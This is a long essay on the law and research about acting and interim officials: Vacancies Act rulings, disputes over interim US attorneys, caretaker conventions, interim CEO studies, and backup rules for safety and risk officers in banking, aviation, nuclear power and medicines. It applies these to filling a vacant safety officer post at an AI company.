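The agency that handles immigration applications had no director in June 2019, so officials created the post of principal deputy director, put Ken Cuccinelli in it and declared him the first assistant. He then became acting director and cut the time asylum seekers had to prepare for their first interview. In *L.M.-M. v. Cuccinelli* (2020), the trial court found that he had never been an assistant, because his post would cease to exist once a director took office and he would never work under one. The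 court set aside the new time limits for the asylum seekers who had sued.

An AI company could quickly make the same move. If its framework names "the deputy safety officer" as the stand-in, the chief executive could wait for the safety officer to resign, then create a deputy post and appoint an ally to it. The court's answer suggests a simple defence: the company could recognise only a deputy who was already working for the officer before the vacancy.

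*Bullock v. Bureau of Land Management* (2020) arose after the bureau, which manages about a tenth of the land in the United States, had gone more than three years without a confirmed director. The executive branch had covered the post with 32 consecutive temporary orders, and William Perry Pendley was the last person to run the bureau this way. The government argued that he was only exercising delegated authority, but it had often presented him to the public as the acting director. The judge called the arrangement "a matryoshka doll of delegated authorities" and barred Pendley from using the director's powers. The judge later threw out three land-use plans for Montana.

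The Department of Homeland Security had a written order of succession but still got the succession wrong, according to six judicial opinions issued between August 2020 and January 2021. Its secretaries had drawn up one list of stand-ins for disasters and another for resignations and deaths. When the secretary resigned in 2019, the official who took over was next on the disaster list but not on the resignation list. One court also held that an acting secretary could not change the list, because the statute gave that power to "the Secretary".

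A fallback rule can therefore fail for clerical reasons, and a stand-in's decisions can remain open to challenge long afterwards. Companies are less exposed to lawsuits of this kind, but the principle in the last ruling applies well to them too. An interim safety officer should not be able to choose their own successor, because one dubious appointment could then lead to others.

### Federal prosecutors and the 120-day rule

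The biggest dispute over acting officials began in 2025 and has now reached the Supreme Court. It concerns US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district. Under a special rule that applies alongside the Vacancies Act, the attorney general may appoint an interim US attorney for up to 120 days. After that, the district's judges, who are independent of the executive branch, may choose someone to serve until the Senate confirms a permanent US attorney.

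The Trump administration's method for keeping interim prosecutors longer is clearest in Nevada, where the attorney general had appointed Sigal Chattah as interim US attorney over the opposition of both the state's senators. The Associated Press's *Appeals court says Trump-appointed US attorney in Nevada can't legally serve* (2026) reported that Chattah resigned the day before her interim term ended in July 2025. The same day, the attorney general appointed her as first assistant, the deputy to the now-vacant post of US attorney, and declared that she could serve as acting US attorney.

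The administration also argued that even if Chattah was not lawfully the acting US attorney, the attorney general could still delegate the powers of the office to her. The administration used versions of the same approach in New Jersey, Los Angeles and northern New York.

| District | Prosecutor | Main ruling | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Alina Habba | An appeals court ruled against her in 2025 | She resigned in December 2025 |
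| Eastern Virginia | Lindsey Halligan | A trial court ruled against her in November 2025 | The government appealed in December 2025 |
| Nevada | Sigal Chattah | An appeals court ruled against her on 17 August 2026 | The Supreme Court is reviewing the case |
| Northern New York | John Sarcone | An appeals court ruled against him on 21 August 2026 | The government asked the Supreme Court to hear the case |
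| Central California (Los Angeles) | Bill Essayli | A trial court ruled against him in October 2026 | An appeals court paused the ruling in November |

In New Jersey, the district's judges declined to keep Habba and chose someone else, but the attorney general removed their choice. The appeals court held that only a first assistant who was already in place when the vacancy arose can take over automatically. It also rejected the delegation argument, because the government had given Habba all the powers of the office. After she left, the Justice Department split the job among three officials. In March 2026, a trial court ruled that this was also unlawful because the three together still did the whole job.

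The New York case came out the same way, though one of the three judges dissented. "Text, structure, and history all point the same way," the majority wrote, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*. But the question is closer than this suggests. GAO's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* sides with the government, advising that someone who becomes first assistant after the vacancy may generally serve as the acting officer. The Act refers to the first assistant "to the office", not to the departed officer, so its wording arguably covers a deputy appointed after the vacancy.

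I think the courts have the better argument, because the president's other two options come with strict conditions. The 90-day rule for senior employees would be almost pointless if an agency could hire anyone, name that person first assistant and have them serve as acting officer within days.

In Nevada, a unanimous panel ruled that the attorney general cannot "create a de facto acting U.S. attorney" by delegating all the duties of the office. The Los Angeles Times article *Trump’s top federal prosecutor in L.A. could face new challenge* (2026) noted that the judges did not specify which duties a first assistant may perform. This left open the possibility that Essayli could keep running the US attorney's office in Los Angeles as first assistant, as he had done since a judge ruled in 2025 that he was not lawfully its acting US attorney.

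In October 2026 a judge disqualified Essayli from overseeing two criminal cases but delayed the order's effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court temporarily pauses order disqualifying L.A.'s top federal prosecutor* (2026) reported on 26 November that the appeals court had then paused the order while the Supreme Court considers the Nevada case. One judge wrote that removing Essayli "would leave no one to supervise the federal prosecutors" in Los Angeles. This is the usual argument for tolerating an acting official whose appointment may be invalid, and it is strong in the short term. But the administration could have avoided the problem by choosing one of the officials the Act allows.

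In *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors*, Sheehan (2026) presents the case as a question of whether Chattah can keep running the office without a Senate vote. The outcome could have wider effects, because *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by Sauer, Duva and colleagues in the New York case, asks the Supreme Court to decide two questions. The first is whether a first assistant named after the vacancy began can serve as the acting official, and the second is whether an agency may delegate every duty that is not exclusive to the vacant office. If the justices allow such delegation, the 210-day limit will have little effect on most federal posts.

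### Which prosecutions survived

Courts have treated the work of prosecutors serving unlawfully in different ways. In Nevada, four defendants asked the judge to dismiss their cases or remove Chattah and the lawyers under her, but he removed only Chattah. In New York, the trial judge quashed Sarcone's subpoenas to the state's attorney general, Letitia James, because Sarcone had used authority he did not have.

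The trial court dismissed both of Halligan's cases, against James and against James Comey, the former head of the FBI. Halligan had become interim US attorney in Virginia after her predecessor had used up the 120 days, so the court held that the power to appoint had passed to the judges. It treated all her official actions as void, including the two indictments, which she had personally obtained.

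The difference seems to depend partly on whether someone with proper authority also took part. Career prosecutors can continue a case after a court removes their boss, but no other prosecutor backed Halligan's indictments. The same reasoning supports joint approval in an AI company. If a stand-in's appointment is later found invalid, a release that another authorised person independently examined is easier to defend than one that only the stand-in approved.

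### Who can dismiss the stand-in

Letting judges choose a temporary prosecutor achieves little if the president can immediately fire the person they choose. In February 2026, the judges in northern New York appointed Donald Kinsella, who had more than 50 years of legal experience, to replace Sarcone. The Justice Department fired him the same day. Law&Crime's *DOJ flips out as judges invoke own authority to replace Trump loyalist* quoted the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that "Judges don't pick U.S. Attorneys".

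Roger Rogoff, the judges' choice for top federal prosecutor in Seattle, challenged his dismissal and won in the trial court. Adlin (2026), in *Rogoff Tells 9th Circ. His Firing Furthers Trump's 'Evil' Plan*, reported in October that Rogoff claims the right to stay until the Senate confirms a successor. An appeals court heard the dispute that month. According to Seidel, in *FEDERAL APPEALS PANEL CONSIDERS WHO CAN FIRE TOP FEDERAL PROSECUTORS*, the government's lawyer argued that prosecutors have so much power that voters must be able to blame the president for how they use it. The opposing lawyer replied that Congress wanted these offices to have Senate-confirmed leaders and that the administration was evading this.

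Both arguments have an equivalent in a company. A chief executive can fairly object to being blamed for a safety officer they did not choose and cannot remove. But if the chief executive can fire an interim safety officer whom the board appointed, the board's choice lasts only as long as the chief executive agrees with it. The board could keep the power of dismissal during the vacancy, so that someone is accountable but the person under review does not make the decision.

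An outside body can agree with the executive's choice. In Chicago, the judges appointed Andrew Boutros, whom the attorney general had already appointed on an interim basis. The independent step may still have been worthwhile, because the judges could have refused.

### Do vacancies make agencies work worse?

Court cases decide whether a stand-in served lawfully, but they don't measure how a vacancy affects the agency's work. Piper and Lewis (2023), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, linked vacancies in Senate-confirmed posts to lower agency performance. It is hard to tell whether the vacancies caused this, because a badly run agency may also struggle to attract a new leader.

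In *Actings*, law professor O'Connell (2020) draws on data she collected on cabinet-level vacancies and treats temporary leaders as a normal part of modern government. Acting officials also differ from one another. A deputy with twenty years in the agency may run it better than a new appointee still learning the job. An outsider who expects to leave in three months has less reason to start anything difficult, and the staff have less reason to cooperate.

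Kinane (2021), in *Control without Confirmation*, adds that presidents do not always want to fill a post. Leaving it empty can slow down an agency whose work the president dislikes, and an interim official can pursue policies that would have lost a nominee votes in the Senate. If this is right, a long vacancy is sometimes deliberate, and the person responsible may benefit from the damage. A chief executive who finds safety reviews slow has a similar reason to delay recruitment. That is a reason to set a deadline for filling the post, although a slow search by itself does not prove a bad motive, since good candidates for these jobs are scarce.

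The easiest harm to trace is uncertainty about whether decisions are valid. Many people challenged Social Security decisions in court because Berryhill's authority was in doubt, regardless of how well she had run the agency, and courts were still ruling on these challenges years after she stepped down.

### Caretaker rules: stand-ins who may not decide everything

Under American law, an acting officer generally has all the powers of the permanent one. The Vacancies Act limits who may serve and for how long, but not what they may decide. An acting secretary in their third day on the job can sign a rule that lasts for decades. Britain and Australia take a different approach to governments that are about to face an election or have just lost their majority.

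British ministers stay in office during an election campaign, and essential business continues. But under the Cabinet Manual, the government's guide to its own conventions, they should show restraint in starting anything with long-term effects. They should normally put off major policy decisions, large or contentious contracts and some senior appointments. The same applies after an election with no clear winner, or after a government loses a confidence vote.

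Decisions need not be postponed if the delay would harm the national interest or waste public money. When a decision cannot wait, ministers can make a temporary arrangement or consult the opposition first. Australia's caretaker conventions are similar. They start when the House of Representatives is dissolved and last until the election result is clear or, if the government changes, until the new one takes office.

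The comparison with a vacancy is imperfect, because a caretaker minister still holds the post and has usually held it for years. The minister has experience but lacks a secure mandate. An interim safety officer may lack both, so there is at least as much reason to limit what that person can decide alone.

A caretaker rule at an AI developer would let an interim safety officer keep the tests running, answer staff questions and approve minor updates. The officer could also pause training or withdraw a model at any time. Weakening the framework would normally have to wait, as would publishing the weights of a powerful new model, because published weights cannot be taken back. If the company could not wait, the officer would need the agreement of someone outside the management line, such as the board's safety committee, who would play the role that the opposition has in Britain.

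These conventions are not law, and no court will cancel a contract because a caretaker minister signed it. They work because the opposition may be in power within weeks and can publicise a breach. An AI company has no opposition waiting to take over, so its board would have to write the limits into the framework and check that the interim officer had kept to them. In Britain and Australia, ministers judge which decisions are major, with advice from civil servants. An interim officer making that judgment under pressure to release a model would be tempted to call it a minor update.

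## Interim executives in companies: default powers and what studies find

Companies have far fewer rules than federal agencies for when a senior post falls vacant. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the law on company officers covers who fills an empty office. It sets no time limit on a stand-in and has no equivalent of the federal rule that voids an unauthorised official's decisions. Companies can add such rules themselves, but most of what happens during a vacancy depends on who reports to whom.

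### Where an officer's authority comes from

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's founding certificate provides otherwise. An officer's power therefore comes from the board, either directly or through other officers. The company's bylaws (its standing internal rules) or a board resolution sets each officer's title and duties. The board usually gives the chief executive broad control of the business, and the chief executive delegates parts of it to other executives.

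Under Section 142, if an officer dies, resigns or is removed, the company fills the office as its bylaws provide, or the board fills it if the bylaws have no rule. An officer whose term has expired stays until a successor takes over, unless the officer resigns or the company removes them first. A failure to elect officers does not "dissolve or otherwise affect the corporation", so the company can keep operating.

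Section 142 covers how a vacant office is filled, but not who uses its powers in the meantime. If a finance chief resigns on 1 June and the board appoints a successor on 1 September, the board has followed the law, but the section does not settle who should have approved payments during those three months.

Under Delaware law, a board can name alternates in advance to replace a committee member who is absent or disqualified. By default, a committee has a quorum when a majority of the directors "then serving" on it are present. Under this default, if a two-member committee like Anthropic's safety and risk committee lost one member, the remaining director could meet the quorum and decide alone. Section 142 has no similar provisions for officers.

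### Stand-ins in a company's bylaws

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, names stand-ins for some of its officers in its bylaws.

| Missing officer | Stand-in | Does the stand-in take over automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The chair of the board | No, the chair "may" serve until the board appoints someone |
| President | The vice-presidents, in order of rank | Yes, if the board has ranked them; otherwise it designates one |
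| Secretary | The assistant secretary | Yes |
| Chief financial officer or treasurer | The assistant treasurer | Yes |
| Other officers | Nobody named | No |

A vice-president who acts for a president has all of that president's powers and is "subject to all the restrictions upon" that president. An AI developer could use similar wording for a deputy safety officer, but it should be careful about when the deputy takes over. At Alphabet, the assistant secretary takes over in the secretary's absence or "in the event of the secretary's inability or refusal to act". That makes sense for a secretary who refuses to take the minutes, but a safety officer's job includes refusing, so the same words would let a deputy approve a release that the officer had just rejected.

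It is also unclear whether "absence" includes a vacancy. Alphabet's rule for a missing chief executive mentions death, resignation and removal, while its rule for a president mentions only "absence or disability". A strict reader could conclude that a vice-president may act for a president on sick leave but not for one who has resigned, even though the need for a stand-in is greater after a resignation. A safety framework can avoid this ambiguity by listing both absence and vacancy.

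For most other posts, the departing person's superior decides who does the work. Under Alphabet's bylaws, the chief executive has "general supervision, direction, and control" of the business, and the board may let the chief executive appoint lesser officers. The bylaws do not cover the departure of a department head, but that person's superior already has the authority to direct the work, and so can do it personally or assign it to someone else.

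This is sensible when the power originally belonged to the superior. If a finance chief lets a purchasing manager sign contracts worth up to $50,000 and the manager leaves, the finance chief can sign them. A rule that requires the chief executive and the safety officer to agree is different, because the chief executive never had the power to approve a release alone and would gain it if the safety officer's half passed up the reporting line. By the logic of delegation, that half should return to whoever withheld it from the chief executive, normally the board.

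### A safety post may not be a corporate office

These rules apply to the offices of a corporation, and an AI company's safety post may not be one. That depends on whether the bylaws or a board resolution gave the post its title and duties. Delaware does not require particular titles, and the legal commentary *Delaware Does and Doesn't Define Officer* points out that a company could call its highest-ranking officer "Le Grand Fromage", so the title alone does not settle the matter.

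Anthropic's policy describes its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) as a designated member of staff, which sounds more like an employee with a special assignment than a corporate officer. If so, neither section 142 nor a bylaw about vacant offices would apply to the post. Whoever created it could then fill it, split up its work or leave it empty, as long as this doesn't break the promises in the company's policy.

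A board that approves a policy mentioning a job probably does not mean to create a corporate office, any more than approving a travel policy makes the travel manager an officer. Still, Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, so it may have created an office by resolution without using the word "office". If it did, and the bylaws had no other rule, the board would have to choose the next RSO, which would settle a question the policy leaves open.

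Formal status could protect a safety officer from dismissal. Alphabet's bylaws allow the board to let an executive remove other officers, except those the board appointed. If an AI company had the same bylaw and its board appointed an interim safety officer, the chief executive could not fire that person. An employee whom the chief executive picked for the job under an internal policy would not have this protection.

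Giving the post formal status would not stop the chief executive from filling it themselves. Delaware law lets one person hold any number of offices unless the company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws forbid it. Alphabet's chair, for example, cannot normally hold another office without the approval of two-thirds of the directors. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for its safety officer.

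### When boards choose an interim chief executive

Research on interim leaders in companies has looked mainly at chief executives. Ballinger and Marcel (2010), in *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance*, counted a succession as interim if the chief executive had left and the board had designated someone to serve without announcing a permanent successor. *Appointing an Interim CEO* (2018), a paper by the asset manager PanAgora, found that 798 of 10,537 successions at US companies between 2000 and 2017, or about 8%, were interim.

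Ballinger and Marcel found that publicly traded US companies performed worse while an interim was in charge. The effect on performance and long-term survival depended on whether the interim was also the chairman. It is hard to tell how much of this the interims caused. In a passage that PanAgora quotes, Ballinger and Marcel describe interims as a choice of "last resort", which boards seem most likely to make in a crisis or when they cannot find anyone. A company in that position might have done badly under a permanent chief executive too.

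Later research supports this doubt. *The Selection of an Interim CEO* (Mooney, Semadeni and Kesner, 2017) examined 375 successions between 1998 and 2005. Boards were more likely to choose an interim if the previous chief executive had served only briefly, or was forced out and had no obvious successor.

Intintoli, Zhang and Davidson studied 1,626 CEO departures at large US companies between 1984 and 2007, according to strategy+business' *Reassessing the Impact of Interim CEOs*. Boards named interims after 93 of the 351 forced departures (26%) but only 37 of the 1,275 voluntary ones (3%). The researchers measured performance by quarterly earnings, return on assets and the ratio of each company's market value to the value of its assets, and found almost no sign of poor performance under interims who followed a forced departure. After voluntary departures, operating results were worse but stock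 market returns were not.

One explanation is that a dismissal often leaves the remaining executives fighting over the job, and an interim gives them time to settle down. A retirement usually gives the board warning, so needing an interim afterwards suggests that the board had not prepared. However, the study had only 37 voluntary cases. It also excluded interims who served for less than 45 days, so it would not have counted OpenAI's two interim chief executives of November 2023.

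Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Many Companies Aren't Prepared to Replace Underperforming CEOs* describes a 2010 survey in which only half of directors felt ready to name a permanent successor if they had to, and 39% said they had no internal candidates. On average, the directors expected a search to take 90 days, about a third as long as OpenAI went without a head of preparedness.

Langan and Deuschel's *Interim CEO Successions* (2025) covers successions from 2002 to 2016 at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares. Companies performed worse under a chief executive who followed an interim than under one who took over directly. The gap was smaller where the information needed to choose a chief executive was hard to get and weigh, probably because the extra time helped the board choose well. Such information also seems hard to get and weigh for safety posts at AI companies,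 since few people have done the job and much of their work is confidential.

Boards also seem slow to correct a bad choice after an interim period. *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs?* (2026) found that successors to interim CEOs were considerably less likely than others to leave early because of poor performance, apparently because directors wanted to spare the company another upheaval. A company that has just replaced its safety officer twice might be similarly reluctant to remove a weak new officer.

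### Interims who want to keep the job

An interim who hopes for the permanent post has a reason to look successful quickly. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Passing probation*, tested whether interim chief executives do this through earnings management, the use of accounting choices to change the profit a company reports. They studied 145 interim successions at US public companies between 2004 and 2008.

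The researchers looked at discretionary accruals, accounting items that depend heavily on management's estimates. For example, a company that has sold $100 million of goods on credit has to estimate how much its customers will never pay. If an interim chief executive lowers that estimate from the usual 4% to 2%, reported profit rises by $2 million with no extra sales, though either estimate may be defensible.

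According to the finance magazine CFO, the researchers paired 138 companies that had an interim with similar companies in the same industry that had lost a chief executive at about the same time but chosen a permanent successor. They then compared discretionary accruals during the interim period with those in the eight quarters before and the eight after. The difference was almost 36% greater at the companies with interims. University of South Carolina's *Earnings Management by Interim CEOs to Influence CEO Selection Processes* describes this figure as a difference in how likely interims were to manage earnings, but the method described in CFO suggests a difference in how much they managed them.

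About 23% of the interims won the permanent job. Those who had inflated profits more, by one standard deviation above the average for earnings management, were about 6% more likely to get it. That would raise their chance to about 24% if the 6% is relative, or 29% if it is in percentage points. The advantage was 18.9% at companies whose boards lacked financial expertise and 3.0% where boards had more of it. Close attention from stock analysts also reduced the advantage.

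Companies that promoted their interim did no better over the next one to three years than companies that did not. Chen and colleagues used this result to check whether the interims who managed earnings were simply more capable, and it suggests they were not. But only about 32 of the 138 companies (23%) promoted their interim, too few to rule out a modest difference.

*Are interim CEOs just caretakers?* (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion from a larger set of 1,936 successions between 1994 and 2014. Companies tended to use the interim post to try out candidates whose ability was uncertain. They were more likely to promote interims whose good results came from managerial skill, and the companies that promoted their interims did better in the long run. He and Zhu contrast this trial with the older view of the interim as a "seat-warmer" who keeps the company running until someone qualified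 arrives.

Both findings may be partly right. A trial period shows the board how a candidate performs but also gives the candidate a reason to distort the results. The figures on financial expertise suggest that a trial works best when the people judging it can recognise the distortion.

### How far the findings apply to an interim safety officer

None of these studies measured safety officers, and some of their results clearly do not carry over, since a safety officer has little direct effect on quarterly profit. A bad release under an interim safety officer would also be weak evidence against interims, because the previous officer may have left during the same dispute that made the release risky.

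The research on earnings management is more relevant, because safety assessments also depend on judgements within a defensible range. In the hypothetical case of the release due on 11 June, the testers disagree about whether the company's filters will catch enough dangerous help. An interim safety officer could adopt the more optimistic view without writing anything false. That view may go unchallenged until someone gets past the filters, whereas an optimistic estimate of how many customers will pay their bills tends to come to light when they do not pay.

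The bigger difference is who awards the permanent job. An interim chief executive has to impress the board, which wants real profits and has reason to look for inflated ones. An interim safety officer may have to impress the chief executive, who wants to release the model and has less reason to question a reassuring assessment. The safety officer is therefore probably more tempted to misreport. *CFO promotion based incentives and earnings management* similarly argues that finance chiefs may manage earnings because they hope for promotion. Finance chiefs are a closer comparison because they also work under a chief executive.

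But some chief executives want a strict safety officer. After a serious accident, or before selling shares to the public, a company may need someone whom regulators and investors trust, and a candidate could win the job by stopping a release. OpenAI paused some of its training while Saachi Jain was its interim head of safety systems, although it is unclear how much she was responsible for that. A candidate's incentive to be strict depends on what the person making the appointment wants at the time, so it gives little protection against a chief executive who is in a hurry.

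Interims who do not want the permanent post may put off anything expensive. Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* quotes an interim chief executive who did not want to "commit millions of dollars in spending" just before a successor was named. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Interim CEO and Corporate Long-term Investment*, found that companies in an emerging market spent significantly less on research and development under interims. An interim safety officer might also hold back spending on testing.

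The closest evidence on conduct outside finance comes from Chinese companies. *A double-edged sword* covers listed companies not owned by the state between 2010 and 2019, and links interim chief executives to lower levels of both socially responsible and socially irresponsible activity. If safety officers behave similarly, an interim would do little to weaken or improve a company's safeguards. That might be acceptable for a month, but the interims in the study by Chen and colleagues served for nine months on average, long enough for an AI company to release several models.

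Zhao, Guan and Wu (2024), in *“Timely help” or “one disaster after another”*, recommend strong constraints on the incentives of interim executives who may get the permanent job. For purely transitional interims, they put more weight on ability and effective oversight.

The most useful constraint on an interim safety officer who wants the permanent post is for the board to make that appointment. The candidate then has to impress the directors instead of the executive whose release is under review. At least one director should be able to read an evaluation report, much as a director with accounting experience can read a balance sheet. The board should also speak directly to the testers.

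A company could instead bar the interim from the permanent job, much as the Vacancies Act usually bars a president's nominee from acting in the post, but this might discourage good candidates from standing in. It also would not make an insider independent, because a deputy who returns to her old job after three months may still need a pay rise or a good reference from the people whose model release she delayed.

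## Regulated industries that require cover for a missing safety or risk officer

Airlines, banks, nuclear plants and drug companies all need a licence or answer to an outside supervisor. Their regulators have used this authority to set rules, which differ widely, on who may fill in for certain safety and risk officers. These companies therefore have less freedom over an empty post than company law alone would give them.

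| Regime | Who may stand in | Qualification | How long | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance: approved senior managers | A member of staff chosen by the firm | The firm must find the person "fit and proper" | Less than 12 weeks, or until the regulator decides on a replacement | The regulator may need notice of the absence, but not routinely of the stand-in |
| US nuclear plants: plant manager and shift supervisor | The manager's designated successor; a licensed operator in the control room | An operator's licence for control-room command | No fixed limit, but a shift may be short-handed for only two hours | The regulator, within 30 days, when a licensed operator leaves |
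| US airlines: director of safety and other managers | Nobody on an acting basis; the airline appoints a new holder | Training, experience and expertise | No fixed limit | The regulator, within 10 days |
| EU medicines: qualified person for pharmacovigilance | A back-up arranged in advance | Able to do the qualified person's work | No fixed limit | Regulators get the qualified person's name and can inspect the back-up plan |
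| Banking, Basel principles: chief risk officer | Nobody named, but in principle not another senior executive | Skill and authority to oversee risk | No fixed limit | The supervisor and the public, if the bank removes the officer |

### UK finance: twelve weeks, or until the regulator answers

In the UK, regulators must approve each person before they take certain senior posts in financial firms, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Approval can take months, and a senior manager may leave suddenly. *SUP 10C.3A The 12-week rule* (2026), a section of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, lets a firm appoint a stand-in without approval for less than 12 weeks in any 12-month period.

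Under the old version of the rule, regulators had three months to decide on an application, so the cover could run out before they answered, even if the firm applied on the first day. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes a shorter deadline for the regulators. During the pandemic, the FCA let firms that only it regulated apply to extend cover to 36 weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Conduct Regulator Extends Absence Cover Under Senior Managers Regime* (2020).

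Since 24 April 2026, a stand-in can stay past 12 weeks if the firm submits a complete application for a replacement within that time. If a chief risk officer quits without warning on 1 June and a stand-in starts the same day, the firm has until 23 August to apply. If it applies on 10 August and the regulator approves the candidate on 10 November, the stand-in will have served for more than five months. If the regulator refuses and the firm appeals, the stand-in can remain until the appeal ends. Similarly, an acting official in the US government can stay past the 210-day limit while a nomination is pending.

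A firm can use the rule only if the absence is temporary or "reasonably unforeseen". If a manager and the firm agree on a retirement date a year ahead, the firm has had time to get a successor approved and cannot use the rule. The firm also cannot gain time by changing stand-ins. If one person covers for ten weeks, the next can cover for only two, unless an application is pending.

The reform also requires the firm to make sure that the stand-in is fit and proper for the job, though it may take into account how short the appointment is. Burges Salmon's *Time's up*, a law firm's commentary, describes this as a way to reduce misuse. The check is limited because the firm assesses its own choice. The FCA does not routinely ask firms to report that they are using the rule, but they should tell it anything it would expect to know, such as a reason to doubt the stand-in's suitability.

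The FCA requires firms to assign certain responsibilities to named senior managers. If one of those managers is absent, another senior manager the regulator has already approved should take over these responsibilities. An unapproved stand-in might run the department but could not take on the whole job. An AI company could divide a safety post in the same way, with the deputy running the tests and a director taking over the power to approve releases. The company would have to choose that second person carefully, because in a UK firm the chief executive is also an approved senior manager and could take on the duties.

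The UK's other financial regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), now expressly applies its conduct rules for senior managers to people standing in under its own 12-week rule, according to TLT's *PRA publishes Phase 1 SM&CR reforms*. Stand-ins who ignore a serious risk may therefore face discipline personally, which gives them a reason to resist a chief executive who wants a quick approval. The prospect of discipline may also make good candidates reluctant to stand in.

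### Nuclear plants and medicines: arranging cover in advance

American nuclear plants must decide who will stand in for the plant manager before the manager is absent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes standard technical specifications, model conditions that plants adapt for their operating licences. These make the plant manager responsible for the overall operation of a reactor unit and require the manager to designate in writing who takes over that responsibility during any absence. The manager or the designated successor must approve each test or modification that affects nuclear safety before it goes ahead.

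This approval resembles an AI safety officer's approval of a release, but the nuclear rule explicitly allows a designee to give it. Work can therefore continue when the manager is away, and nobody can argue that the decision has passed to the power company's chief executive. Like Alphabet's bylaw on a missing president, though, the rule mentions absence and does not clearly cover a resignation.

The control room has stricter rules because an accident can develop in minutes. If the shift supervisor in command steps out while the reactor is running, someone with an active senior operator's licence must take over. When the reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling, an ordinary operator's licence is enough. The NRC examines operators before it licenses them, so a plant cannot solve a staffing problem by approving an unqualified colleague itself.

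If a member of the shift crew is unexpectedly missing, the plant may run below its minimum staffing for up to two hours if it acts immediately to find a replacement. It therefore needs more licensed people than a normal shift requires. AI developers have no equivalent licence, but they could set the qualifications a stand-in needs according to the decision being made. For example, they might let any member of the safety staff pause a training run, but let only a few approve the release of a model with dangerous abilities.

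Directive 2001/83/EC requires a company that sells medicines in the EU to have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance available permanently and continuously. This person is responsible for the system that collects and assesses reports of side effects, and must live and work in the EU. The company must give their name and contact details to the national regulator and the European Medicines Agency.

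A 2012 implementing regulation adds that the company must describe its back-up arrangements in its pharmacovigilance master file, which regulators can inspect. Neither text limits how long the back-up can serve. A limit matters less here than in government, because the company's duty continues throughout the vacancy. The company is arguably in breach on the first day if the qualified person resigns and nobody is covering. A competent back-up who takes over at once protects patients while the company recruits, though the company could let the temporary arrangement continue for too long.

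The medicines rule is a useful model for reports of violations at AI companies. A report about a dangerous side effect loses much of its value if it sits unread for a month, and so does an engineer's warning that the company skipped a test. The back-up has to be able to read the reports and act on them from the first day, so they need access to the files and knowledge of the products. The EU rules also allow the company to appoint a qualified person without medical training, provided that someone medically trained assists them.

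### US airlines: removing a post takes the regulator's consent

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires large US airlines to have a full-time director of safety, along with directors of operations and maintenance, a chief inspector, and a chief pilot for each category of aircraft. The airline must list the names of the people in these posts in its manual and notify its FAA office within 10 days of any vacancy or change. The eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations, publishes these requirements under the title *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*.

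If the director of safety leaves, the airline has to put a qualified person in the post, even if that person expects to stay only a few months. The rule does not provide for acting officers. Anyone in the post must be qualified through "training, experience, and expertise" and understand the safety standards that apply to the airline. The FAA's *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms* describes how the agency uses résumés and references to check an applicant's experience.

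An airline "must have" a director of safety serving full-time, so on a strict reading it breaks the rule as soon as the post is vacant. In practice, the FAA has been more lenient. Its 2012 guidance for inspectors, *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69*, noted that the regulations set no limit on a vacancy. It allowed a "reasonable duration", which, based on industry practice at the time, might be 10 to 60 days. The guidance expired in May 2013, and the FAA planned to move the contents into its permanent instructions.

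An airline that could not fill the post within the 10 days had to explain the vacancy. It could also ask the FAA to accept a candidate with comparable experience of a different kind, but not one who lacked a required pilot's or mechanic's certificate. This exception made sense for an industry with few suitable candidates, and AI safety also has few. The FAA decided whether to grant it, so an airline in a hurry could not lower the standard on its own.

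The airline can also ask to operate without the post, but it must show that it can reach the highest degree of safety with fewer or different managers. If the FAA agrees, it amends the airline's operations specifications, which set the conditions under which the airline may fly. Unlike an AI company, an airline therefore cannot avoid its duty by abolishing the post unless its regulator agrees.

An airline can keep flying during a vacancy, however, because the director of safety does not approve each flight, and pilots, mechanics and dispatchers have their own duties and qualifications. It can cope with a few weeks' vacancy more easily than an AI developer whose safety officer must approve the next release.

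### Banks: a chief risk officer with no other job

Banks face a more specific problem, because the colleagues best placed to cover for a chief risk officer are often the people whose decisions the officer checks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from around the world, recommends in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) that large banks have a chief risk officer who is independent of revenue-earning businesses and has direct access to the board. It adds that, in principle, the chief financial officer, chief operating officer, head of audit or another senior manager should not also hold the post, which it calls "dual-hatting".

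The principles do not mention temporary cover. A finance chief who takes over risk has a conflict of interest from the first day, although a bank could argue that six weeks of cover is not a second post. If the finance chief bought long-term bonds in May and takes over risk in June, he or she then has to decide whether those bonds were too risky. A deputy from the risk department may have less standing with the board but would not be judging their own investment. The EU's code of practice for AI similarly separates the executives who build models from the one who monitors the risks.

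The committee also wanted the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. If the bank removes the officer, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Outsiders then learn that the post is empty, and a chief executive cannot quietly remove an officer who often raises objections. The principles are not law and depend on national authorities to apply them. In the United States, a federal rule requires large bank holding companies to appoint a chief risk officer with appropriate experience. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022.

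### Silicon Valley Bank's missing chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mainly served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities while interest rates were very low. These securities lose value when rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, SVB announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank failed on 10 March.

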